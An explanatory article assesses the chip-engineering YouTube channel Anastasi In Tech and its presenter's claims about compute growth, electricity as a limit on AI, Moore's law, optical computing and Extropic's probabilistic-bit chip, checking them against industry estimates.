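# Anastasi In Tech on compute, energy limits and the pace of AI

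## Who makes Anastasi In Tech, and how reliable is it?

Anastasi In Tech is an English-language YouTube channel about computer chips and the machines companies build from them. Anastasiia Nosova, who describes herself as a chip design engineer, founded and presents it. Its episodes cover transistors, light-based processors, chip factories and the very large data centers that train AI models. Many recent episodes start from the worry that AI is running short of electricity.

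The channel opened on 4 April 2020. By 8 June 2025 it had 260,000 subscribers, 88 videos and 14.3 million views, according to vidIQ's *Anastasi In Tech YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), and its videos averaged nearly twenty minutes. A copy of the channel page from late August 2025 shows 296,000 subscribers. By then, several of that year's episodes on light-based computers and on materials to replace silicon had each drawn between 300,000 and 430,000 views, a large audience for semiconductor engineering.

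Nosova also writes a newsletter on the business of semiconductors and AI, part free and part paid, which has run to 34 issues according to Reletter's *Deep in Tech Newsletter*. Her later podcast, Deep In Tech, began on 30 July 2025 with an episode on spintronics (computing with the magnetic spin of electrons) and had reached sixteen episodes by 26 March 2026, according to CastFox, which estimates that a new episode gets at most a thousand listeners. Several episodes only direct listeners to the full version on YouTube, so nearly all of her audience follows her there. The copyright line in Podstatus' *Deep In Tech* (2025) names a limited company, Deep in Tech GmbH, so the work is partly a business.

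She describes her background only briefly. In *The End of Computing As We Know It*, an Anastasi In Tech episode apparently from spring 2026, she says "I am a chip design engineer" and adds that she is building a startup, without saying what it does. The author's note on her newsletter lists experience in semiconductor research and development. Many of the channel's early videos cover how to become a hardware engineer, which books to read and why one might choose another career. The sharpest criticism of her concerns chip manufacturing, which is a different trade from chip design. Designers lay out the circuits, and a separate company, often the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes the chips.

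### Compute and power

Nosova's arguments rely on the concepts of compute, training and inference. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run an AI model, or the hardware that does it. Training builds a model from data in a single job that can occupy a data center for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, which happens every time someone types a question into Claude or Gemini. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but models produce a great many answers.

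Most of this work happens on GPUs, which Nosova explains clearly to Brian Tristam Williams of the electronics magazine Elektor (Williams, in *The Future of AI Is Forged in Silicon*). A conventional processor, or CPU, takes a few complex tasks one after another, while a GPU has thousands of simple cores that work at once. Engineers developed that design for graphics, but it also suits AI, because an AI model spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers together. Each entry in the result is a sum of products that does not depend on any other entry, so a thousand cores can work out a thousand entries side by side.

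Those cores draw electricity, which for a whole site is measured in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A gigawatt is a rate of energy use, so a site that draws one gigawatt for a day uses 24 gigawatt-hours of energy. Nosova says that by 2030 AI could consume as much as 44 nuclear reactors supply, which means something like 44 gigawatts, day and night.

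In the Elektor interview, Nosova puts the new AI sites at 500 megawatts "and rising", or half the output of a nuclear reactor each. Keegan reports in *Amazon building 30 data centers in Indiana running its custom chips* that Amazon's Indiana site, where the company is building 30 data centers to run Anthropic's models, will draw up to 2.2 gigawatts, enough for a million homes. Nosova's March 2026 podcast episode on Hyperion, a site Meta is building, puts it at five gigawatts.

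Power also shapes where these data centers go. Builders can choose places with natural gas and quick permits, because for most purposes the distance to users hardly matters. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points out that a model takes far longer to process a request than a signal takes to cross the globe.

### How she builds an episode

An episode usually covers one technology or one site and builds its explanation from the underlying physics. *The End of Computing As We Know It* is typical. It covers a chip from the startup Extropic that uses random heat noise in its circuits to do calculations. Nosova opens with the 44 reactors and the company's claim of up to 10,000 times the efficiency of today's best GPUs. Before explaining the chip, she discusses the second law of thermodynamics, the physicist Rolf Landauer's finding in the 1960s that even erasing a bit takes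 energy, and what happens inside a transistor when an engineer lowers the voltage.

She discusses the obstacles frankly in the last third. She says the 10,000-fold figure comes from simulations and small tests such as generating an image, "nowhere near data center scale AI yet". Neighboring elements on the chip can disturb one another, increasingly so as the chip grows. Programmers would need new software, while GPUs keep improving. She concludes that the idea may change computing for some kinds of problem, or may end up as a very expensive random number generator.

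So a viewer who leaves after two minutes gets a different message from one who watches to the end. It would be unfair to quote the opening as her view, but she is still responsible for choosing it.

The physics in the middle is mostly sound, though it is the physics of somebody telling a story. At one point she says that the industry is building trillion-dollar machines "just to simulate randomness". Her own description of a language model, a minute earlier, tells against this. The model does billions of operations to work out how probable each possible next word is, and then draws one word at random. The operations are the expensive part. The random draw costs next to nothing on an ordinary chip, and a device that made it free would leave most of the bill in place. (Extropic's case rests on doing a different sort of calculation altogether, which is harder to convey in a sentence.)

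Episodes carry sponsorship. In the Extropic episode, Nosova pauses just before the main explanation to recommend Mammouth, a subscription service that offers several companies' AI models through one interface, and she repeats the firm's own statistics and price. The description of her 6 February 2025 episode on Q.ANT, a German maker of light-based chips (Anastasi In Tech, 2025), begins with a discount code for Incogni, a service that removes personal data from the web. Neither sponsor makes chips, and neither episode credits the chip company it covers as a sponsor.

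Her other income is more closely tied to her subject. She sells a course on technology and investing. She has also posted a list of photonics companies to watch, including Broadcom and Lumentum, on X, where she had 8,310 followers in May 2026, according to SocialPruf. This gives her a reason to find new hardware exciting, as does the fact that exciting videos get watched, but none of it shows that payment has influenced any particular claim.

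### What counts as evidence of her views

The Elektor interview is the best single source. It is long and covers chips, power, Moore's law and the concentration of the industry, and she answers in her own words. It is undated, but Williams describes Nvidia as a $4 trillion company, which suggests the second half of 2025. But Williams asks friendly questions and never presses her on a figure.

Full episode transcripts are nearly as good, and better in one respect, because they preserve her hedges and the order of her points. Her posts on X are short but also first-hand. In one thread, drawn from a keynote she gave on photonics, she explains in seven steps why she expects light to replace copper wiring between chips.

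Episode descriptions are weaker evidence, because they are written to make each episode sound important and tend to present its subject as the biggest problem in AI. On Podbean's *Deep In Tech*, Nosova describes the Hyperion episode as explaining why "power, not algorithms, is now the real constraint". Six weeks earlier, she had described an episode on optical links as explaining why copper is becoming "the biggest bottleneck in AI infrastructure". The two claims may be compatible, since wiring and power are different kinds of limit and copper links themselves waste energy. When only a description is available, it shows that she covered a subject and hints at the angle.

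Titles are weaker again. The newest video on the channel page in late August 2025 was "HUGE Breakthrough In Computing with Light". Those words leave open what the device was, who made it, how large the gain was and whether Nosova believed in it after a quarter of an hour of explanation. And the titles change. The running times in a list of Anastasi In Tech videos from May 2025 match those on the August page, so one can follow a video from one name to the next:

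| Running time | Title in May 2025 | Title in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 28:15 | New Light-Based Computer Takes Over! | This Is The Future of AI |
| 21:43 | New Computer Breakthrough: Light-Speed Unlocked ! | New Light-Based Computer Takes Over |
| 23:04 | New Chinese GPUs and the Truth about DeepSeek. NVIDIA is out? | DeepSeek: What It Means For The Future Of AI |
| 11:37 | New Deepmind AI: This is The Future | How AI Designs Computer Chips |

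The title "New Light-Based Computer Takes Over" moved from one video to another, about a different machine, within a few months. That looks much more like a search for wording that attracts viewers, which is ordinary practice on YouTube, than a change of opinion about the machines.

Titles can also distort the claims they describe. The Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist group, reposted one of her episodes as *New Computing Breakthrough achieves 100 MILLION Times GPU Performance!* The description below says that probabilistic computing "reportedly" gives 100 million times better energy efficiency than the best Nvidia GPUs. The headline omits "reportedly" and replaces energy efficiency with performance, but a chip can use very little energy for each calculation and still be slow. The video seems to be the one the channel now lists under the plainer title "Probabilistic Computers Explained".

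### The SemiWiki criticism

Specialists have publicly criticized her at least once, in a thread on SemiWiki, a forum for people in the semiconductor industry. The thread is named after her video *3 New Groundbreaking Chips Explained*. Daniel Nenni, who started the thread, founded the forum and has worked with chip manufacturers and design-software firms in Silicon Valley for 37 years, according to a podcast biography from EMD Group. The thread is undated but probably from spring 2024, because its number comes shortly after that of SemiWiki's thread on the March 2024 launch of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and its posters refer to the second half of 2024 as still to come.

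Nenni wrote that he enjoyed the channel and found the videos "very informative", but that Nosova "does get some things wrong", and he thought she was weak on manufacturing. His main example was Nvidia's Blackwell chip. By his account, she said Nvidia made it on TSMC's N4 process instead of the newer N3 because N3's yield was low.

Yield is the share of a factory's chips that work. Nenni objected that when Nvidia started designing Blackwell, N4 was the only process with a finished design kit (the rules and models engineers need to lay out a chip) for high-performance work. He wrote that Intel's rival process was not ready and Samsung's had serious yield problems. If he is right, N3 was never an option, so its yield cannot have been the reason.

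Another poster partly defended her. Defects fall more or less at random on a silicon wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose a mature process has 0.1 defects per square centimeter. The yield is then about 90% for a phone chip of one square centimeter and about 45% for a chip of eight square centimeters. On a newer process with 0.3 defects per square centimeter, those yields fall to 74% and 9%.

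Blackwell's chips are about that larger size, roughly 800 square millimeters according to the title of Xebec's *Nvidia introduces Blackwell (800mm2 reticle limit N4P dies)*. The poster argued that a process can be good for Apple's phone chips and still be hopeless for chips this big, which is why Nvidia usually waits for an older process to mature. He added that Intel did much the same in 2012, when it launched its small desktop chips on a new process about a year before its large server chips.

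Nenni could be right about the design kits and the reply could also be right about large chips. In that case, Nosova gave the wrong reason for what Nvidia did, but the obstacle she named was real and would probably have stopped Nvidia anyway. The thread includes only Nenni's paraphrase of her words, so it is hard to say how wrong she was.

Later events don't show why Nvidia chose N4 either. Nvidia confirmed later in 2024 that Blackwell had low yields even on N4 and said it had fixed the problem by changing the design, AleksandarK reported in *NVIDIA Resolves "Blackwell" Yield Issues with New Photomask*. That points to a fault in the chip's layout, and Nvidia had chosen the process years before.

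The other comments in the thread are less substantial. One poster complained that she had oversimplified Blackwell's move from the eight-bit numbers of earlier chips to a less precise four-bit format. A second doubted the complaint, understanding the four-bit format to be an extra option for inference, not a replacement for the older one. The last poster, who had watched some of her videos a few years earlier, thought she relied on the same sources as other technology channels and picked up their misunderstandings along with their facts.

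Readers can test that last charge figure by figure. In the Elektor interview, she names the research group Epoch AI as the source of her numbers on the growth of computing, so anyone can look them up. The 10,000-fold gain in the Extropic episode is the manufacturer's claim, and she presents it as one.

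## Does she think chips and electricity limit AI?

Nosova thinks both chips and electricity limit AI, and she worries more about electricity. Her fullest account is in the Elektor interview, which eeNews Europe published, most likely in the second half of 2025. When Williams asks whether there will soon be too many AI chips, Nosova calls an oversupply "highly unlikely" because more people are using AI and the models need more computing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, take up to ten times the compute of older ones. She says compute grows four- to fivefold a year, while hardware performance improves only 1.3-fold.

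She argues that hardware is so far behind that small improvements to today's chips won't close the gap, and that the industry needs "fundamental innovations in computing". She doesn't see building more data centers as a long-term answer either, because the newest ones already draw 500 megawatts and often need more power than the local grid can deliver. She therefore predicts that whoever secures "cheap, abundant power" will win the AI race.

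### What the growth rates measure

If demand grows fourfold each year, it outgrows hardware by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1, per year. If it grows fivefold, the factor is about 3.8. Compounded over three years, the gap reaches a factor of about 29 to 57.

That would be a crippling shortage if labs had to make do with the chips they started with, but they can buy more or run them for longer if they can raise the money. A lab's compute is the number of its chips times the speed of each times the hours they run, and Nosova's 1.3 describes only the chips' improvement.

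The other rate supports her argument less than it seems to. She credits both numbers to Epoch AI, which did publish a growth rate of four to five times a year in 2024, but that rate was for the compute developers had used to train their leading models. It doesn't show that they wanted more than they could get. If anything, it suggests that supply kept pace with the largest training runs. It also leaves out the compute used for inference, which would rise with the number of users. And the tenfold increase from reasoning happens only once, so it shouldn't be compounded every year.

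Nosova's figure of 1.3 times a year looks low for a single chip's performance and makes most sense as a measure of performance per dollar. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, that Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years, which works out at 1.7 to 2 times a year. But he adds that the price rises by 50% to 100% over the same two years, so performance per dollar improves by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6 a year.

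On that reading, a rough calculation can test whether money could fill the gap. The largest technology companies plan to invest $630 billion to $700 billion in 2026, 62% more than in 2025, according to Fortune's *Inside Meta's chaotic AI boomtown in rural Louisiana* (2026). Multiplying the 1.62-fold growth in spending by the 1.3-fold growth in compute per dollar gives about 2.1, so the compute they can buy roughly doubles in a year. A single lab can make its biggest training run grow faster than that for a while by giving it a larger share of the chips, but reallocating chips can't make the whole industry's compute grow faster.

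Rental prices support her view on oversupply better than the growth rates do. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU that many AI companies bought in 2023 and 2024. It costs its owner about $1.40 an hour, and AI labs have signed two- to three-year contracts to rent it at up to $2.40 an hour. Patel says that if newer chips were plentiful, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Patel attributes the higher prices to newer models, which get more valuable work out of the same chip.

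He also estimates computing needs from revenue. If Anthropic adds $60 billion of revenue over ten months, it needs about $40 billion of computing to serve it. At roughly $10 billion a gigawatt, that is four more gigawatts. This estimate reflects demand much more closely than the size of past training runs does, though it depends on customers continuing to spend.

Rental prices can't show whether chips or power is the binding constraint, meaning the limit currently holding back progress. An H100 offered for rent is already installed in a building and supplied with electricity, so a shortage of either chips or power would push up its price.

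### Colossus 2 and Hyperion

Nosova's podcast episode of 23 November 2025 covers Colossus 2, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI began in Memphis, Tennessee. In her episode description on the podcast directory Castbox, she calls it a "million-GPU supercomputer" and promises to explain why AI companies are turning into energy companies.

Her point about energy companies holds up. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to get power quickly, possibly because it expected faster approval there. The million GPUs were still a goal. The first cluster had about 110,000, and later additions brought the total to at least 440,000 by June 2026, although together those newer chips had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s.

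Her "500 megawatts" figure was also slightly premature. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report in *xAI's Colossus 2* that the largest single working cluster outside Google, the older Colossus 1, drew about 300 megawatts in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 2 drew 239 megawatts in October 2025, 490 in April 2026 and 946 in June.

The same estimates support part of her argument. Between October and June, compute at Colossus 2 quadrupled because its owners installed four times as many chips of much the same kind. Power also rose almost exactly fourfold, and the cost went from $9.1 billion to $35.8 billion.

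If compute per watt improves at her figure of 1.3 times a year and the largest machine's computing power keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, the successor to a one-gigawatt machine would need 29 to 57 gigawatts three years later. Either that growth has to slow or chips have to become efficient much faster, which is why she is so interested in new hardware.

Her episode of 3 March 2026, "World's Largest AI Data Center and AI's Next Phase", covers Hyperion, Meta's site in northern Louisiana. Hyperion had no chips running then and still had none in late November, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*. *Meta Hyperion* projects 1.1 gigawatts of computing equipment at the end of 2028 and 2.1 gigawatts a year later. The five gigawatts in her description are Meta's eventual goal.

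Hyperion is nonetheless a good example of her claim that power is the real constraint. Satellite images from September 2026 show three of the nine buildings complete, with their cooling nearly installed. Epoch AI bases its date for the first 1.1 gigawatts on two gas plants that the utility Entergy expects to finish by the end of 2028. Unless the site gets power sooner, those three buildings will be without it for about two years. A third plant should follow in 2029. The Next Web counts ten gas plants that Meta is funding, which would be consistent with the site continuing to grow beyond two gigawatts.

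In her Hyperion description, she contrasted power with algorithms and left chips out of the comparison. Three weeks later, she went further in the *Deep In Tech* episode list, where she introduced an episode on Korean AI chips by saying that power is becoming "the real bottleneck for AI".

She may also be the source of a longer account of Hyperion. In DevX's *AI Power Now Means Owning the Grid*, the journalist Joe Rothwell quotes an engineer who "walked through Meta's Hyperion plans" and who says that compute and power, rather than ideas or algorithms, constrain AI. The wording is close to her episode description, but Rothwell doesn't name the engineer, and the similarity isn't enough to attribute the quotations to her.

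### Forty-four reactors

The 44 reactors Nosova mentions at the start of her Extropic episode would produce about 385 terawatt-hours of electricity if they ran for all 8,760 hours of the year (a terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours).

The International Energy Agency forecasts that data centers will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double the present level and equal to Japan's yearly use, according to Particle.news' *Big Tech Seals Nuclear Power Deals to Keep AI Data Centers Running*. That figure covers data centers of every kind, including those that store photographs and run company payrolls. Nosova's 385 terawatt-hours would be about 41% of that total, or at most four fifths of the expected increase, which is quite plausible for AI alone.

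Nosova's figure of 44 gigawatts may even be low. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects American data centers to add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030. At the 2026 rate, the United States alone would add 44 gigawatts in a little over two years. The agency's forecast also looks cautious by comparison, since 945 terawatt-hours a year averages only 108 gigawatts for the entire world. Data centers seldom draw their full capacity, which narrows the difference but does not remove it.

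She uses reactors only as a unit of measurement here, and nuclear plants will supply little of this power soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that the nuclear agreements of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet could provide about 6.9 gigawatts by the early 2030s, less than a sixth of her 44 gigawatts. One of these deals, for an advanced reactor in Tennessee, covers 50 megawatts.

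Rothwell's DevX article gives a far larger figure, saying data centers could reach 20% of global energy use by 2030. He doesn't attribute this to the engineer, and there is no good reason to attribute it to Nosova. It is also very unlikely. The agency's 945 terawatt-hours would be around 3% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. A fifth of all energy use, including fuel for cars and furnaces, is roughly as much as all the world's power stations now generate.

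### Can builders find the power anyway?

Patel agrees that AI needs enormous amounts of electricity but doubts that this will hold it back for long. Only three companies make the big combined-cycle gas turbines, the most efficient kind, and their order books are full, but SemiAnalysis tracks orders at more than sixteen makers of gas-powered generating equipment. Builders can use converted aircraft engines, truck-style piston engines or fuel cells, and the cloud company Nebius is running ship engines for a Microsoft data center in New Jersey. Patel expects each of these types to supply tens of gigawatts, and hundreds in total.

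Patel thinks the existing grid has room too. Utilities size it for the hottest days of the year, when demand runs 10% to 20% above average, so much of its capacity is idle most of the time. He says data centers could use another 20% of the roughly one-terawatt grid, or 200 gigawatts, if there were enough batteries or backup plants to cover those few peak hours. He concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

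Patel's economic argument bears most directly on Nosova's. Many of these alternatives are inefficient, but he says that hardly matters, because doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 only from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50. Equipment at $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for a combined-cycle plant, adds a few cents an hour. Colossus 1 suggests he is right. Its 300 megawatts served about 230,000 GPUs, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so the more expensive equipment would add $2,600 per GPU, or six cents an hour over five years of continuous use.

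"Cheap" is probably the wrong word in her prediction about who will win. A company that pays twice as much for electricity but opens a year earlier ends up with much more money, because the chips cost far more than the power and earn so much while they run.

Patel worries more about labor, which he calls a "humongous constraint". He expects builders to cope by having factories in Asia assemble whole sections of a data center, with the cooling and wiring already in place. His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, points out that a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts would take more than 400,000 workers, and the US has perhaps 800,000 electricians.

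By June 2026 his own firm had estimated the grid headroom in each American region, meaning the supply that planners can rely on minus peak demand and a required reserve. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and their colleagues put national headroom already close to zero and expect it to turn negative by 2027. In PJM, the largest American grid, an auction for 2027–28 secured a reserve of only 14.4% against a target of 20%, a shortfall of about 6.5 gigawatts.

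New power supply arrives slowly. The grid gains barely 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year, less than the demand data centers alone are adding, and factories and homes need some of it. Gas turbines and the large transformers that go with them take three to four years to arrive, up from the usual 18 months. Solar farms and batteries each add more than 20 gigawatts of rated capacity a year, but planners count much less of it as dependable. All the solar farms in a region stop producing at about the same time, so each new one does less to prevent an evening shortage. Some utilities promise a data center 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029.

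This supports Nosova's remark that new sites often need more power than local grids can supply. It doesn't refute Patel, since Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect builders to bypass the grid by generating power on site. They forecast that well over half of new American data centers will do so from 2028, and report that the turbine shortage was far easier to overcome than many had feared. Outsiders can't easily check these forecasts because SemiAnalysis sells access to the models behind them.

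Generating power on site has become practical partly because AI companies now accept more interruptions. Data centers traditionally aimed to run 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. Many of Meta's new ones aim for 99%, which allows more than three and a half days, and have no backup generators. Backup costs about $1 million per megawatt, so leaving it out saves about $2 billion on a two-gigawatt site.

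Nosova is right that electricity may limit when and where a company can build if it wants to open a very large American site in 2027. Over a longer period, Patel's case looks stronger, because companies can pay for power that does not come from the grid.

### Chips and memory

Patel doesn't think money can do the same for chips, at least not quickly. Making the most advanced ones requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. He expects ASML to be the tightest limit on AI compute by 2030. He doubts that ASML could speed up much even if customers offered to pay more, because its supply chain is so complicated.

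Nosova pays more attention to chip manufacturing than her remarks about power suggest. In November 2025 she covered a $50 billion chip factory in Texas, and on Castbox she promises to explain why "even billions of dollars can't guarantee success". Twelve days after the Hyperion episode, according to Podbean, she covered an American startup that wants to print chips with X-rays. In her video "This New Chip Factory Could Save America", she examines Terafab, a Tesla and SpaceX project to make their own advanced AI chips. The title makes her sound hopeful about the project, but it is weak evidence given how the channel chooses its titles.

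Memory is another bottleneck in Patel's interview, which has a chapter on an "enormous incoming memory crunch". AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and a manufacturer can't quickly convert a processor factory to make memory, because the two use different equipment. Stacking memory cells in layers would produce far more memory from each pass through ASML's machines, but Patel says manufacturers don't plan to do this until the end of the decade or early in the next.

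Nosova's interview is consistent with a shortage like this. She tells Williams that compute, memory and the links between chips have to advance together, because improving only one "creates new bottlenecks in the others". This is closer to Patel's view than her later episode descriptions, where she treats power as the one real bottleneck.

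## Does she think Moore's law is over, and can new chips ease the limit?

"Moore's Law isn't dead, but it has certainly evolved," Nosova tells Williams. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, manufacturers kept it going mainly by making components smaller. She says progress now comes less from shrinking than from "smart 3D designs", and she traces the change through the shape of the transistor.

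A transistor is a switch in which an electrode, called the gate, turns current on and off in a strip of silicon called the channel. In the older planar design, the channel lies flat with the gate on top. As engineers shortened the channel, a gate on only one side could no longer fully stop the current, and some leaked through even when the switch was off. Around the 22-nanometer generation, manufacturers turned the channel into an upright fin and wrapped the gate around three sides of it, which gave the FinFET its name. Nanosheet transistors, which Nosova says the next AMD and Apple chips will use, replace the fin with a stack of flat ribbons, each completely surrounded by the gate.

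She expects the biggest gains over the coming decade to come from new materials, including carbon and "2D" materials, which are sheets one or a few atoms thick. Eventually, she expects what the industry calls CMOS 2.0. CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips, and today's chips put nearly all their transistors in a single layer. Under CMOS 2.0, manufacturers would stack several layers, making each with the material and technology best suited to its task.

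She also expects much from backside power delivery, which moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, away from the signal wires. A processor core runs at about 0.7 volts, so a chip that uses 1,000 watts draws more than 1,400 amps. The energy a wire loses as heat rises with the square of the current, so thicker, shorter power wires save energy without changing how the chip computes.

In June 2026, IBM announced a chip technology that fits her description. It puts almost 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail by stacking and staggering them vertically, according to *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026). But the chip is only about twice as dense as the one IBM showed in 2021, and doubling every two years would have made it more than five times as dense. Two research chips are a rough measure of an industry, and IBM thinks the new one could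 reach the market within about five years. Nosova accepts that progress has slowed. Podbean lists her January 2026 episode on chip laboratories as explaining "why transistor scaling slowed down". She is right that Moore's law "isn't dead" in the sense that engineers keep fitting in more transistors, but the claim is generous if it means that they still double the number every two years.

### Doubling times

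A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln g years. This formula lets us compare Moore's law with the two growth rates Nosova takes from Epoch AI.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, under Moore's law | 1.41 times | 2 years | 5.7 times |
| Density of IBM's research chips, 2021–2026 | about 1.15 times | about 5 years | about 2 times |
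| Hardware performance, in Nosova's figures | 1.3 times | 2.6 years | 3.7 times |
| AI compute, in Nosova's figures | 4 to 5 times | 5 to 6 months | 1,000 to 3,100 times |

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not its performance. Doubling the transistors won't double a chip's speed if running them all at once would overheat it, or if slow data delivery leaves them idle. Performance can also improve without extra transistors, for example when an AI model uses less precise numbers. So the gap between 1.3 and 1.41 doesn't show that Moore's law has failed.

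Whether Moore's law still holds makes little difference to her argument. Even if performance improved by 1.41 times a year, compute growing four- to fivefold would outpace it by a factor of 2.8 to 3.5 every year.

### Moving data with light

Nosova doesn't expect one technology to close the gap. She wants compute, memory and interconnect (the links that carry data between chips, or between parts of one chip) to advance together, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a GPU spends 50% of its time calculating, 30% waiting for memory and 20% waiting for other GPUs. Doubling its calculating speed cuts the total time by a quarter, so the job runs 1.33 times as fast. Even infinitely fast calculation would only double the speed, because the waiting would remain. Real chips do some of these things at the same time, so the arithmetic is less simple, but the slowest part still limits the overall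 speed.

She most wants to change the interconnect. In her interview with Williams, she says electrical links are reaching physical limits on speed and power. A copper wire loses more of a signal as the data rate rises, so engineers have to shorten the wire or use more energy to drive it. Optical fiber has far less of this problem and already connects many of the servers in a data center.

In the usual arrangement, the signal still leaves the chip as electricity and crosses a circuit board through copper to a plug-in module, which turns it into light. Co-packaged optics puts the converter in the same package as the chip, so the signal travels only a few millimeters as electricity. This makes repairs harder, because a technician can swap a failed plug-in module in minutes but can't easily replace a part inside the package.

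This technology has already reached commercial products. Nvidia announced network switches with co-packaged optics in March 2025. Those switches carry traffic between servers, known as "scale-out" traffic. Nosova also expects light to take over the "scale-up" links between chips within a single system, though copper is harder to displace there because it is cheap and the distances are short.

### Calculating with light

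She tells Williams that she is "most excited" about silicon photonics, the technology of building optical components on silicon chips. She wants to use it for "computing itself" as well as for connections. Most of an AI model's computation is multiplication and addition, which an optical processor can do with light. It can represent a number by the brightness of a beam. Sending the beam through a material that lets 30% of the light through multiplies the number by 0.3, and a detector that collects several beams adds their numbers.

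An optical chip uses almost no energy to multiply numbers, but it does use energy to get them in and out. To multiply a list of 1,000 numbers by a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, it performs a million multiplications and needs only about 2,000 conversions between electricity and light. The energy used per multiplication is therefore very low as long as the grid stays the same. But a large language model has far more numbers than one optical chip can hold, so the chip would have to keep loading new grids, changing a million settings each time.

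*Optical diffusion models for image generation* (2024) describes a design with the same strengths and weaknesses. Fixed optical layers remove noise from an image step by step and use almost no energy themselves, but the electronics that feed in the image and read it out set the limit. Nosova's forecast that the next big leap will come from "tightly integrating photonics with electronics" suggests that she sees this difficulty. The description of her December 2025 episode on graphene is less careful, with a promise to explain "why computing with light beats electrons".

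Both uses of light could save energy, but they are at very different stages. Co-packaged optics improves an existing use of light in data centers, while optical computing has to outperform GPUs at the task they are best at.

### Turning noise into computation

Nosova has covered several unusual kinds of hardware, including brain-inspired chips and computers that use base three instead of base two, according to the podcast's episode list on Castbox. Her 2026 episode on Extropic's thermodynamic computing chip, which uses heat noise to compute, shows most fully how she judges such ideas.

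Near the start of the episode she asks, "what if the problem isn't a lack of power?" This is consistent with her view that power is the bottleneck, because a site's computing capacity equals its power supply multiplied by the computation it gets from each watt. Making the chips at a one-gigawatt site twice as efficient adds as much capacity as a second gigawatt would. Later in the episode she calls energy "the biggest constraint in AI today".

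Her claim that a 10,000-fold gain "changes the whole economics of AI" is more doubtful. By Patel's figures, electricity is only about 7% of the cost of running an H100, so even a chip that used no electricity would save at most about 7%, unless it was also cheaper to buy. Companies that can't get more power for a site at any price would gain the most.

Anastasi In Tech clearly explains how a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, works. An ordinary transistor receives enough voltage to be firmly on or off. At a much lower voltage, the energy barrier between the two states is so small that the random jostling of electrons sometimes pushes charge across it, and the output flickers between zero and one. A control voltage makes one value more likely than the other.

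The randomness that Nosova says "comes for free" does take a little energy. Extropic's flickering circuit uses about 350 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule) for each random bit, according to Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. That is about 120,000 times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, which she mentions earlier in the episode. They estimate that making the random bit takes no more than about a quarter of the energy used to run the p-bits. The rest is used to set the control voltage, keep the p-bits in step and send their values to one another.

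The p-bits can compute once they are connected. Each one takes the value +1 or −1 and responds to a weighted sum, s, of its neighbors' values. In the simplest version, its chance of becoming +1 is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2s)), which is 50% when s is 0 and 88% when s is 1. After many rounds of updating, the network visits each pattern of values with a probability proportional to e^(−E), where E is the pattern's "energy" and depends on the weights. Training adjusts the weights until patterns that look like the training data have low energy, so the network produces them most often.

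She says the system settles "after a while". The central problem for Jelinčič and colleagues is how long that takes. A network trained on pictures of both dogs and airplanes has two deep valleys of low energy, with a high ridge of meaningless patterns between them. The chance of climbing a ridge falls exponentially with its height, from about 1 in 22,000 for a height of 10 to about 1 in 485 million for a height of 20. A more capable model has higher ridges and can get stuck for a very long time. Extropic's solution borrows from diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. It chains up to eight simpler networks, each of which removes some noise from the previous one's picture, so none of them has to cross a high ridge.

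### The 10,000-fold claim

The energy needed to make one picture is the number of networks in the chain multiplied by the rounds of updating, the number of p-bits and the energy per update. With 250 rounds and 4,900 p-bits, Jelinčič and colleagues estimate about 1.6 nanojoules per network, or 13 nanojoules for a chain of eight. A small conventional model that makes pictures of similar quality needs around 100,000 nanojoules on an Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020. That is nearly 8,000 times as much energy, close enough to the advertised figure.

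Nosova says that Extropic's "early silicon shows" this gain, then adds a caveat about simulations and small tests. The image test was itself a simulation. Extropic had built and measured the random-bit circuit but estimated the energy used by everything around it. Jelinčič and colleagues say their model "almost certainly underestimates" the energy a complete device would use, though they expect it to be right within a factor of ten. If the estimate were ten times too low, the gain would still be nearly a thousandfold.

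The choice of task matters more. The pictures were thumbnails of clothing with every pixel reduced to black or white. When the same team moved on to small color photographs, it needed an ordinary neural network to translate between the photographs and the p-bits. The combined system matched a conventional one while using roughly a tenth of the energy. The gain fell from 10,000-fold to tenfold on this harder task because the ordinary network still had to do about a tenth of the original work, which better p-bits can't reduce.

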